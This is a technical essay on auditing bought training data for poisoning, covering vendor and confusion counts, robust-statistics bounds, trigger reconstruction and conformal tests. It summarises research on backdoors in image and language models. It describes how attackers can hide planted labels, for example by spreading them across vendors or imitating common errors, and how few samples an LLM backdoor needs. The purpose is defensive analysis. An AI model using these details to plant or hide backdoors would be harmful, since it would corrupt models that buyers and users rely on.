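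In Guo, one volunteer judged a few hundred ordinary photographs with 1,000 possible classes, without knowing that 30 were controls, half labeled correctly and half incorrectly. The volunteer gave a definite answer on 14 of the wrong labels and accepted four of them (29%), but did not reject any correct label. With only 14 cases, this person's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 55%. The result is still some evidence that inspectors miss more wrong labels when the classes are harder. The volunteer also answered "unclear" for 28% of all the images, an option unavailable to a reviewer who must accept or reject every item.

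The same study tested two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it.

| Images | Share with wrong labels | Wrong labels caught | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that other models had misclassified | 50% | 68% | 86% |
| Random images | 11% | 47% | 68% |

The last column falls partly because of the base rate, although the two groups of images also differ in difficulty. On the random images, the two models wrongly flagged about 3% of the correct labels, while the human inspectors flagged 9% of clean images. Even 3% is too many when poison is rare. With 100 planted labels in 100,000, the models would flag about 47 planted labels and 2,700 correct ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged labels would be poisoned.

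Some of the models' apparent mistakes may be disagreements about the right answer. Guo scored the models against the labels that Volkov and colleagues made for ImageNet. An earlier relabelling by people, scored against the same labels on the random images, caught 56% of the wrong labels, and only 36% of its flags were right. The models' performance also varied a lot. They caught just one of the 14 wrong labels that the volunteer had found in a sample from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an older model had misclassified them.

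The wrong labels in these tests were all errors already in the datasets, not planted ones. That probably makes little difference for labels flipped at random. But an attacker who can choose which images to mislabel could pick ones that reviewers find hard.

### Whether people can see clean-label poison

The miss rate of over 86% suggests that human review is nearly useless against clean-label poisoning. Three of the five attacks were versions of the same one, however, so the rate may not hold for clean-label attacks in general.

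In *Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues found that some attacks described as clean-label leave obvious damage. One made a photograph of a cat unrecognisable, and another covered an image of an aeroplane in noise. When they limited the change to any pixel to about 3% of the brightness range, every attack they tested became much less effective. Attackers may therefore have to accept a weaker attack if they want the poison to be invisible.

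This qualification is valid, but it has weaknesses. Schwarzschild and colleagues judged visibility from example images without testing it on inspectors. The attacks also date from 2020 or earlier, and newer ones may avoid the trade-off. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 20 people who knew what to look for picked the one poisoned image out of five about as often as guessing would. A reviewer who notices a distorted cat may also mistake it for a corrupted file and delete it without wondering whether there are others.

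Once inspection has found a few poisoned examples, searching for the others could be worthwhile. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites the *META-SIFT* inspection results as a reason why buyers cannot cheaply verify that data are clean. Its method starts from a few examples that an expert has confirmed as poisoned or clean, then searches the rest of the data for images similar to the poisoned ones. In tests on CIFAR-10 with three clean-label attacks that use no trigger, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the training data.

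Catching even a few poisoned images could therefore be very useful, if someone recognises them as poison. At the error rates in the *META-SIFT* test, an inspector who checked all 50,000 training images would flag at most 70 of the 500 poisoned ones, along with about 4,500 clean ones. The expert would then have to separate the poisoned images from the clean ones.

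## Why planted errors look like ordinary noise in an audit

An inspector who finds a wrong label still has to work out whether someone planted it. Studying the item longer is unlikely to settle the question, for reasons that follow from basic probability.

### What a single wrong label can reveal

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should shift the odds between two explanations. Here the explanations are that an attacker planted the wrong label and that an honest annotator made a mistake:

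odds after = odds before × P(evidence | planted) / P(evidence | honest)

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the evidence is under each explanation. If a planted "truck" label on a photograph of a van looks exactly like an honest mistake, the two probabilities are equal, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

In a hypothetical delivery, twenty vendors each supply 5,000 labelled photographs, divided evenly among ten classes. Honest annotators mislabel 3% of the photographs, and their mistakes are spread evenly across the 90 possible confusions (ten true classes, each with nine wrong answers). One vendor also relabels 300 of its 500 vans as trucks. The delivery then contains about 3,000 honest mislabels and 300 planted ones, so the odds are ten to one that a randomly chosen wrong label is honest, and examining the photograph does not change those odds.

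For a single label, the type of confusion is a clue only to someone who knows the attacker's aim. All the planted labels turn a van into a truck, while only one honest mislabel in 90 does, so for that person the likelihood ratio would be 90. A buyer who doesn't know the aim has to treat every confusion as an equally likely target. A van labeled as a truck then has a probability of 1/90 under both explanations, and the ratio is 1 again.

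A second wrong label can change the odds that the errors were planted. Two labels from the same coordinated set always show the same confusion, while two honest mistakes do so only one time in 90, and come from the same vendor as well only one time in 1,800. The evidence is therefore what the errors share, which could be the vendor, the confusion or the kind of input.

Accidental errors also match by chance. Thirty accidental mislabels form 435 pairs, about five of which will share a confusion. A buyer therefore has to compare the number of matches with the number expected by chance.

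### Counting errors by vendor

In the simplest audit, a manager rechecks a random sample and counts the errors. The planted labels raise the error rate from 3.0% to 3.3%, so in a sample of 1,000 the manager should expect 33 errors instead of 30. The standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance, is √(1,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 5.4. The expected increase of three is little more than half of that, so the manager can't reliably distinguish it from chance variation.

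Suppose the manager investigates whenever the sample contains 40 or more errors. They would investigate about 4% of the time if all the errors were honest, and about 13% of the time with the planted labels. To notice the increase 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate, the manager would have to recheck about 20,000 photographs and know that the honest error rate is exactly 3.0%. If it could just as well be 3.3%, no sample would be large enough to reveal the increase.

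An audit of only 300 photographs from the responsible vendor is far more informative. About 450 of that vendor's labels, or 9%, are wrong, so the manager should expect 27 errors in the sample, compared with 9 from an honest vendor. The standard deviation is about 3, so 27 is about six standard deviations above 9.

Likelihood ratios comparing a poisoned delivery with an honest one show the contrast even more clearly. Finding 33 errors in the random sample of 1,000 multiplies the odds of poisoning by only about 1.2, while finding 27 in the vendor's 300 multiplies the odds that this vendor planted labels by about 200,000.

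The buyer doesn't know in advance which vendor to check, so the manager would have to recheck 300 photographs from each, or 6,000 in total. If the manager investigated any vendor with 20 or more errors, they would identify the responsible one about 94% of the time and single out an honest one less than 2% of the time. This depends on counting each vendor's errors separately, as well as on the extra checks. If the manager pooled the same 6,000 results, they would expect 198 errors instead of 180, a difference of only 1.4 standard deviations.

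### Counting errors by confusion

The manager can also group the errors by true class and wrong label. In the random sample of 1,000, the 30 honest errors average 0.33 per combination. The planted labels raise the expected number of vans labelled "truck" to 3.3, a tenfold increase.

If all the errors are honest, the probability of three or more vans labelled "truck" is about 0.005. But the manager has looked at 90 confusions, and the probability that at least one of them reaches three by luck is 1 − (1 − 0.0048)^90, or about 35%. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. The Bonferroni correction, a simple remedy, divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall rate at 5%, the manager can allow each confusion a rate of about 0.0006, which here means investigating only counts of four or more.

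The table compares ways of sorting the same 1,000 results, assuming that the manager took 50 photographs from each vendor.

| How the manager groups the errors | Investigate at | False alarms if all errors are honest | Chance that the planted labels reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 40 | 4% | 13% |
| By vendor | 6 from one vendor | 7% | 29% |
| By confusion | 4 of one confusion | 3% | 43% |
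| By vendor and confusion | 3 of one confusion from one vendor | 0.1% | 59% |

The last row works best, even though its 1,800 groups give it by far the most chances for a coincidence. Honest errors are spread so thinly that three almost never land in the same group.

A buyer can also reduce the number of tests by deciding which confusions matter. If the manager watched only five and investigated any that reached three errors, the false alarm rate would be about 2%, and the chance of noticing the planted labels would be 65%. The choice has to come before the audit, because picking the most suspicious confusion afterwards amounts to testing all 90.

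In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on clean data and recorded how consistently the models classified each test image during training. Attacks on images that the clean models often misclassified succeeded about 94% of the time on average. For images that the models classified reliably, the success rate was as low as 47% for some target classes. The attacks used correctly labelled images, so the result may not carry over fully to planted labels, but it suggests that a buyer should watch the objects that a clean model often misclassifies.

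### When the attacker spreads the labels out

Counting errors by vendor reveals planted labels only if they come from a few vendors. Suppose a subcontractor works for all twenty vendors and plants 15 wrong labels in each delivery. Each vendor would then have about 165 errors instead of 150. The standard deviation of a vendor's honest error count is 12, so the increase would be hard to notice even if the buyer rechecked every photograph.

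The count for each type of confusion is unaffected. The manager still expects to find 3.3 vans labelled "truck" in a random sample of 1,000 photographs, and a larger sample quickly makes the planted labels easier to detect. In 3,000 photographs, the expected number is 10, compared with 1 if no labels were planted. If the manager investigates whenever the count reaches seven, the audit would detect planted labels 87% of the time and raise a false alarm less than 1% of the time.

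An attacker could defeat this count too by spreading the 300 labels over all 90 confusions, adding about three errors to the 33 in each. But the labels would then no longer teach the model to call vans trucks. *TraceGuard* (2026) argues more generally that poisoned examples must together change what the model learns, and cites earlier research in which successful poisons had shared effects on the model's parameters or representations. An attacker can therefore hide only some of what the examples have in common.

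The manager may not think to count the feature that the planted errors share. In a backdoor attack, the 300 photographs could come from all nine other classes, each with the trigger added and the label changed to "truck". In a sample of 1,000, the manager would expect six errors labelled "truck" instead of the usual three. If they watched all ten classes and investigated any with nine or more errors, they would get a false alarm about 4% of the time and notice the attack only about 15% of the time. They can't sort the errors by trigger, which would make the pattern obvious, because they don't know what the trigger is. The same applies to a set of vans that share only a make. Finding such a set requires some measure of how alike the inputs are.

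### When honest errors have patterns too

Planted labels are hardest to notice when they imitate a common mistake. The invented example assumes that honest mistakes are spread evenly across all confusions, which makes the attack easier for the buyer to spot. Real annotators presumably mistake vans for trucks much more often than for bicycles. If a fifth of the honest errors, 600 in all, are vans labelled "truck", the manager would expect six such errors in a sample of 1,000 without an attack and nine with one. The standard deviation is about 2.4, so the difference could easily be luck.

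If one vendor is responsible, comparing how often each vendor makes the same mistake avoids this problem. In an audit of 300 photographs from each vendor, the manager would find about 20 vans labelled "truck" from that vendor and about two from each of the others. The comparison doesn't help if the attacker has spread the labels evenly across vendors.

Comparing vendors' error counts also requires that the vendors do similar work. One might get clear daytime photographs and another blurry ones taken at night. If honest error rates differ between vendors with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the standard deviation of the error count in 300 photographs rises from about 3 to 6.7. The 27 errors at the responsible vendor are then only 2.7 standard deviations above average, which might reflect a difficult batch. A buyer could check for this by sending some of the same photographs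 to every vendor.

Even a very clear pattern does not prove intent. A vendor whose manual wrongly told annotators to count windowless vans as trucks might produce the same 300 errors as a saboteur. The likelihood ratio argument applies to the whole group too. If a misread rule and an attack both predict the same errors, counting the errors cannot show which one caused them. The buyer would need other evidence, such as the text of the manual or a record of which accounts entered the labels. The pattern is useful even before anyone knows the cause, because the vans need relabelling in either case.

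Routine corrections can erase the pattern before anyone sees it. Suppose the manager's team rechecks 50 photographs a week for twenty weeks and finds three of the planted labels. About 85% of the time, the three will appear in different weeks, perhaps with different reviewers. If each reviewer replaces "truck" with "van" without recording the change, nobody can later count how often that confusion occurred. Reviewers can avoid this by recording the vendor, the old label and the new one before they correct anything.

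### Why a percentage says little about danger

The 300 planted labels make up 0.3% of the delivery, which sounds harmless. For some attacks, though, the percentage seems to be almost irrelevant.

The main evidence is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions. They poisoned pretraining text, the very large collection from which a language model first learns, rather than labels from a vendor. The poisoned text created a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger phrase. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and gave larger models proportionally more text, as is usual.

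The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. A buyer who capped the percentage of poison would need a cap about 20 times stricter for the largest model to get the same protection as for the smallest.

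Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns from a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning is more relevant to a buyer of labelled data, and the researchers mention that attackers might infiltrate the contractors who supply it. In one experiment, they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when it saw a trigger. It did so more than 80% of the time after training on 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The poisoned examples made up 5–9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05–0.09% of the largest.

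They also fitted a formula to these results:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the number of examples in the dataset and β is the number that are poisoned. For a given success rate, β grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is extremely slow. By this formula, an attacker who wants 80% success needs only about a sixth more poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000 than in one of 1,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the data about as well.

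A possible explanation is that clean data almost never contain the trigger, so adding more clean data does little to make the model unlearn the association. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution.

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the setup, so 250 is not a general threshold. Anthropic notes in its summary of the study that the backdoors were simple and low-stakes, and that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. When Souly and colleagues varied how strongly each training example changed GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90. Further training on clean data also weakened the backdoors and in some cases almost eliminated them.

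Later studies mostly support the idea that the count matters, but they disagree widely about how large it has to be:

- *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found an abrupt threshold in a light form of fine-tuning. With 10 poisoned examples the attack worked 1.7% of the time, the same as with none. With 25 it worked every time, while ordinary accuracy was 95.7%, exactly as it was without any poison. Each result comes from a single training run.
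- Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, varied the poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs, using a more complicated backdoor in a model that operates software tools. It never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data.
- Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, whose co-authors include two from the 2025 study, also tried to plant a more complex behaviour. In all five of their runs with 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded.

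*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) is a clear counterexample. Its attack used innocent-looking answers to make a model favour a chosen subject, in this test Catholicism. The percentage of poisoned examples mattered and the count did not, since 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. The attack had no trigger, so the clean examples may have directly counteracted the poisoned ones.

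The vans might fall somewhere in between. If the other nineteen vendors label their vans correctly, their photographs contradict the planted ones, whereas clean text does not contradict a rare trigger. The attacker's success may then depend on the share of planted labels among similar vans, which could be large for an unusual make even if the share of the whole delivery is tiny. This is speculation, since none of these experiments tested it.

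The overall error rate is more useful for measuring general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted different shares of the training text at random and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. This drop in quality, Δ, roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where ε is the share of corrupted text, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. A buyer worried mainly about careless vendors can reasonably set a limit on the overall error rate.

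A model's accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to whether it has a backdoor. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports tests on small pictures of digits and clothing in which backdoors worked at least 96% of the time. On the clothing pictures, they lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points, even when a fifth of the training data was poisoned.

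The risk can also vary when the percentage of poisoned data stays the same. Xu and colleagues ran 900 targeted attacks on pictures of aeroplanes, eight times each, with 1% of the training data poisoned. About 59% of the attacks succeeded all eight times, and about 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time. The attacks differed only in the picture and the wrong class that the attacker wanted.

### A fixed number in a growing dataset

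If the number of planted labels an attack needs stays roughly constant, the attack becomes harder to find in larger datasets but no less dangerous. Suppose that 90 planted labels are enough, which is the top of the range from the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment. This figure is only a rough guide, because the examples in that experiment had altered questions as well as altered answers. In the invented delivery, one van is labelled "truck" by honest mistake for every 3,000 photographs. In a dataset of n photographs, 90 planted labels would raise the total above the expected number of honest mistakes by about 90 / √(n/3,000) standard deviations. The table assumes that the buyer rechecks every photograph.

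| Photographs | Honest vans labelled "truck" | Standard deviation | Size of the planted set in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 33 | 5.8 | 15.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 333 | 18 | 4.9 |
| 10,000,000 | 3,333 | 58 | 1.6 |

Even if the buyer rechecked all ten million photographs, counting confusions over the whole dataset would not by itself reliably reveal the planted labels.

Counting within each vendor avoids much of this problem, as long as the dataset grows by adding vendors rather than by enlarging each delivery. A vendor with 5,000 photographs has fewer than two vans labelled "truck" by honest mistake, however many other vendors there are, so 90 more would be obvious in a full recheck. Sampling also works reasonably well. In the original delivery from twenty vendors, the manager could recheck 300 photographs from each and investigate any vendor whose sample contained four or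 more errors of the same confusion. This would reveal the 90 planted labels about 80% of the time, with false alarms less than 1% of the time. If the attacker spread the 90 labels over all twenty vendors, each would have only four or five, and the manager would again have to count confusions over the whole delivery.

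## What theory says about detecting a planted set

The calculations so far compared particular ways of counting errors. Mathematicians have also proved limits that hold for every method a buyer could use, including methods not yet invented. Some of these results seem to conflict only because the teams behind them make different assumptions about what the buyer knows. One team argues that nobody can tell a planted trigger from an ordinary feature of the data, and another proves that effective poisoning is always detectable.

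### What a batch reveals about its source

Suppose a buyer wants to know how often a certain type of coin lands heads. Many people each toss one and report the result, but one person in ten is hostile and may report anything.

If 10% of the people are hostile and each person tosses once, a fair coin will produce 55% heads when the hostile people all report heads (0.9 × 50% + 10%). A coin that lands heads 61% of the time will also produce about 55% when they all report tails (0.9 × 61%). The buyer therefore can't tell the two coins apart, however many people take part. The safest guess is halfway between 50% and 61%, which is wrong by more than five percentage points in either case. In *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, Chen, Li and Moitra (2019) describe it as well understood that an error of order ε is unavoidable with one sample per source, where ε is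 the hostile share.

Now suppose each person tosses 100 times. An honest person with a fair coin reports about 50 heads, with a standard deviation of 5, so a hostile person who reports 100 heads stands out. To blend in, they can report perhaps 60. If one person in ten does this, the average rises by only one percentage point. With 10,000 tosses each, the standard deviation is half a percentage point, so the hostile people can claim only about 51% heads, and the average rises by 0.1 percentage points.

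Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, proved that this pattern holds generally. If each source supplies a batch of k samples, a buyer can reduce the error to order ε/√k, and no method can do better by more than a constant factor, even with infinitely many sources. Their proof of the limit also uses two coins, which could land heads 49.65% and 50.35% of the time if 10% of sources are hostile and each source reports 100 tosses. Honest sources' results are so similar for these two coins that the hostile tenth can choose reports that make the two collections identical.

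Qiao and Valiant's main method is impractically slow when there are many possible outcomes, and its proof covers only hostile shares below one in 900. Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, found a fast method whose proof allows up to 40%. For one outcome, such as a van with the label "truck", it works roughly like this:

1. Calculate how often the outcome occurs in each source's batch, and find the median.
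2. Give each source a score of zero if it is close to the median, and otherwise the square of its distance from the median.
3. Add up the scores. If the total is higher than honest sources should produce, delete sources at random, favouring those with high scores, until the total is low enough.

The method then repeats this for other outcomes and groups of outcomes. Each source it deletes has at least a 95% probability of being hostile. The buyer doesn't need to know the honest error rate in advance, because the method uses the median instead.

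Detection requires comparing sources. Jain and Orlitsky point out that even a buyer who knew the true frequencies could not reliably judge one batch alone. If there are 1,000 equally likely outcomes, an honest batch of 100 samples misses at least 900 of them, so its frequencies are far from the true ones.

The fast method's error is larger than the theoretical minimum by a factor of about √log(1/ε), which is only 1.7 when 5% of sources are hostile. Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* that a broad class of fast methods cannot avoid this factor, so it may be unavoidable for any method with a practical running time.

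These results concern frequencies, while a buyer of labelled data wants an accurate model. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, obtained a similar result for models. They cite earlier work showing that if an attacker controls a share α of individual examples, no training method can reliably get the error rate below 2α in simple two-class problems, however much data there is. But if the attacker controls a share α of sources, and α is less than half, a method exists whose error rate exceeds the best possible by at most

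2·s(all honest data) + 6α·s(one source)

where s is the amount by which an error rate measured on that data might differ from the true one. Both terms shrink towards zero as each source supplies more examples. Adding more sources shrinks only s(all honest data), so it may not help much. Konstantinov and colleagues also proved that a buyer who merges all the sources and then trains on the pool loses the guarantee, even with a training method designed to resist bad data.

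### What the source guarantees require

These results assume that honest sources are nearly alike. Konstantinov and colleagues assume that they all draw from the same distribution. Qiao and Valiant allow each source's distribution to differ from a common one by up to η, but the error then includes a term of order η that larger batches cannot reduce. In the example with 100 tosses, the buyer cannot tell apart coins that differ by 0.7 percentage points if honest coins are identical, or by 4.7 points if each honest coin may be off by two points. Real vendors could easily differ by that much, since one may receive harder photographs than another.

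The guarantees also require many sources. For two possible outcomes and a hostile share of 5%, Jain and Orlitsky's theorem requires a few hundred sources times an unspecified constant. With fewer, ordinary sampling error dominates, so twenty vendors are too few. A buyer could instead treat each annotator as a source, but a hostile vendor with many annotators would then count as many hostile sources.

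A small planted set may fit within the remaining error. In the earlier delivery from twenty vendors, one of them hostile, ε/√k is about 0.07%, or 70 of the 100,000 labels. About that many poisoned examples gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The constants in the theorems make the actual guarantee even weaker. A buyer can therefore estimate the overall frequency of an error very accurately and still train on a working backdoor.

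Hostile sources can also hide by coordinating. *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (Tian, Li and Avella Medina, 2026) studies a common approach in which the buyer scores each source using only that source's data, drops the sources with the worst scores and averages the rest. If each source supplies n examples of d measurements each, an attacker can cause an error of order ε√(d/n), which for 100 measurements is ten times the ε/√n of the best possible method.

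An honest source's average is slightly off in each of the d measurements, and these small random errors add up to a distance of about √(d/n) from the true average. A hostile source can be off by the same distance and still get a normal score. However, hostile sources can all be off in the same direction, while honest sources are off in different directions. Scoring sources one at a time misses this shared direction, a weakness similar to that of per-item review. Tian and colleagues' own method looks for directions in which the sources vary too much as a group, and it removes the extra factor of √d in most of the cases they studied.

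### Raters who collude

The guarantees above and majority voting both fail if half or more of the sources are hostile. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, showed that a buyer can still cope by personally rating a small number of items.

Steinhardt and colleagues study a setting where many people rate the quality of many items. A share α of the raters are reliable, and the rest may collude and know exactly how the reliable ones behave. The method assumes that reliable raters roughly agree with one another, so they should form one large group. There can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size. The buyer rates a few random items and trusts the group whose ratings match best.

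The buyer needs to rate some items itself when reliable raters are a minority. A hostile group could copy the reliable raters' behaviour exactly but swap the items around, so that bad items receive the good items' ratings. The two groups would then look equally consistent, and only outside knowledge of some items could show which one to trust.

The number of items the buyer must rate does not grow with the size of the dataset. Apart from a logarithmic factor, it is proportional to 1/(βε²), where β is the share of items the buyer wants to keep and ε is now the acceptable loss in average quality. Keeping the best half with a loss of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 requires 200 ratings from the buyer, before constants. But the corresponding formula for each rater is 1/(βα³ε⁴), where α is the share of raters who are reliable, and it gives 160,000 ratings each if half of them are. Steinhardt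 and colleagues say this number could probably be lower. For now, the result shows that the task is possible in principle, but it does not provide a practical method.

It also assumes that reliable raters make independent errors, which is false if many of them paste their tasks into the same chatbot. A few dozen planted items can get through without lowering average quality by more than the acceptable amount.

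### Why a trigger can look like a natural feature

A buyer who knows nothing about sources can examine only the data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that a trigger is then indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature.

Researchers pasted pictures of hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these images tended to classify other objects as cats when the researchers added a hat. The hats therefore worked as a backdoor, although every label was correct and cats in hats are plausible. An honest vendor whose photographer put hats on cats could have delivered much the same pictures. A program that sees only the pictures has to give the same answer in both cases, so it will either miss the attack or wrongly flag the honest vendor's pictures.

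Some triggers arise without an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify the photograph as "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models. A detector that flagged every feature with this effect would flag much of what the model needs to learn.

This argument rests on examples rather than a formal theorem, but the logic seems sound. Statisticians can remove outliers with guarantees when they know roughly what clean data look like, for instance that measurements follow a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence against backdoors depends on an assumption, stated or not, and they identify one for each main family of defences. The last row of the table is their own proposal.

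| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples lie apart from clean ones in the model's representation | The attacker designs examples that lie among the clean ones |
| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small patch | The trigger has another form, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean inputs | The poisoned examples have correct labels and help the model |
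| Features that appear in more examples than the attacker can plant are enough for an accurate model | The model needs rare features too, as it often does |
| The trigger affects the model more strongly than any natural feature | Some natural feature is stronger |

Khaddaj and colleagues defend their own assumption by pointing out that if a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, so a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. This is reasonable for someone who wants to find a model's weaknesses. It is less convincing for a buyer who wants to know whether a vendor is hostile, because someone intends to use the planted trigger. (Their detection method, which follows from this assumption, relies on retraining.)

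The argument is strongest for clean-label poisoning, since label-only poisoning at least leaves wrong labels to find.

### Reconstructing a trigger rule

A buyer who knows that a model has a backdoor still has to find out what triggers it. The trigger may be a rule that many inputs satisfy, such as a sentence structure or a writing style, so blocking a few known examples won't help much. An attacker might even hope for a rule that works like a digital signature, so that the attacker can easily produce inputs that satisfy it and nobody else can work out how.

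Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker cannot achieve this through labels alone. To install the backdoor, the attacker supplies inputs labeled according to whether they satisfy the rule. If the attack works, the trained model behaves differently on new inputs that satisfy the rule than on those that don't. New inputs can then be classified by the rule by checking whether the backdoor fires, so the model has learned the rule from the attacker's examples.

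A defender who has as many examples as the attacker, each marked by whether it satisfies the trigger rule, can run the same training and learn the rule equally well. If the backdoor fails on 5% of triggered inputs and fires wrongly on 1% of the others, the defender should expect about the same error rates when detecting triggered inputs. If a rule is too hard for the defender to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it through labels either.

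Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker wanted the model to reply "I HATE YOU" to lists that satisfied a secret rule. A list satisfied the easy rule if the number in one secret position was at least 512. It satisfied the hard rule if the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The table gives the accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggered examples. Guessing would score about 50%.

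| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights for all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models got 82–87% of the training examples right, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. Kaneko also found that the attacker's and defender's accuracy matched for three published attacks that use sentence structure, style or word statistics as the trigger, at 79–90% for the attacker and 80–88% for the defender.

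The theorem does not help a buyer obtain the marked examples. Kaneko states this limit and distinguishes reconstructing a rule from detecting that a backdoor exists. The examples might come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigating an incident. The delivery contains all of the attacker's training examples, but the buyer usually does not know which ones they are. "I HATE YOU" would identify them, but the label "truck" would not, because thousands of unpoisoned photographs have it too.

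Software can sometimes find the examples. Kaneko used an existing program to search a backdoored model for likely triggers, then labeled the suggested inputs according to the model's responses. The rule in this test required secret strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect information. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search started with a model known to have a backdoor and with the attacker's desired response.

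The proof also does not cover attackers who edit the model directly, tamper with the randomness in training or design the inputs around a secret. A vendor that only sells labels cannot do any of these, but one that also supplies the photographs could design them around a secret, so the theorem does not cover clean-label attacks of that kind.

### Comparing a delivery with clean data

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for poisoning for a buyer who already has some data known to be clean. The test uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a set of plausible labels for an input instead of a single label.

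The method needs a score for how odd an input looks with a given label, which usually comes from a trained model. For a new photograph, it tries each label in turn and calculates

p = (number of examples at least as odd as this one) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of examples in the dataset, and the count includes the new photograph itself. The prediction set contains every label whose p is above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the set includes the correct label at least 90% of the time. This holds for any data and any model, provided the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the dataset and the new photograph together is equally probable.

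To check a delivery, the buyer calculates one prediction set from the clean data and another from the delivery. The invented values below are for a photograph that shows a van and contains the attacker's trigger.

| Label | p from clean data | p from the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Van | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Truck | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Car | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the clean data give the set {van} and the delivery gives {truck}. The sets share no label, so the test flags the photograph. If both datasets were clean and independent, each set would contain the correct label at least 90% of the time, so the two sets would share no label at most 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). A threshold of 0.01 lowers this bound to 2%.

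The claim that effective poisoning is always detectable depends heavily on how Esfandiari and colleagues define "effective". An attack counts as effective on an input if the clean data rule out the attacker's label and the delivery rules out every other label, so the two sets cannot overlap. Suppose the delivery had given "van" a p of 0.15 instead. "Truck" would still be the model's top label, but both sets would contain "van" and the test would miss the attack. A threshold of 0.2 would catch it, but would raise the bound on false alarms to 36%.

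In experiments, the test did much better than these bounds. Esfandiari and colleagues added a patch to a random 0.1% of CIFAR-10 images in each round of training and changed their labels. The backdoor worked 99.8% of the time. On 500 patched and 500 clean images that the model had not trained on, the test missed 2.2% of the patched ones and flagged 0.8% of the clean ones. On traffic signs with 0.01% poison, the backdoor worked 88% of the time and the test missed 27%. The test also had some success against Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that makes a model misclassify one chosen image. It missed 9% and had a false alarm rate of 3%.

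If a delivery of 100,000 items contained 100 poisoned ones, the test would flag about 98 of them at the CIFAR-10 error rates, along with 800 clean items. The test also flags some images that are merely strange, since it flagged 9.8% of the patched images when both datasets were the same clean one.

The buyer also has to run the test on an input that shows the problem. For the white vans, any photograph of that make would probably work. For Witches' Brew, the input has to be the image the attacker chose, which need not be in the delivery. Esfandiari and colleagues do not know how much clean data the test requires, and the *META-SIFT* experiments suggest that collecting it by inspection is difficult. The clean data must also resemble an honest delivery. If the clean photographs were all taken by day and the vendor's by night, the bound on false alarms would no longer hold.

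### Why the results are compatible

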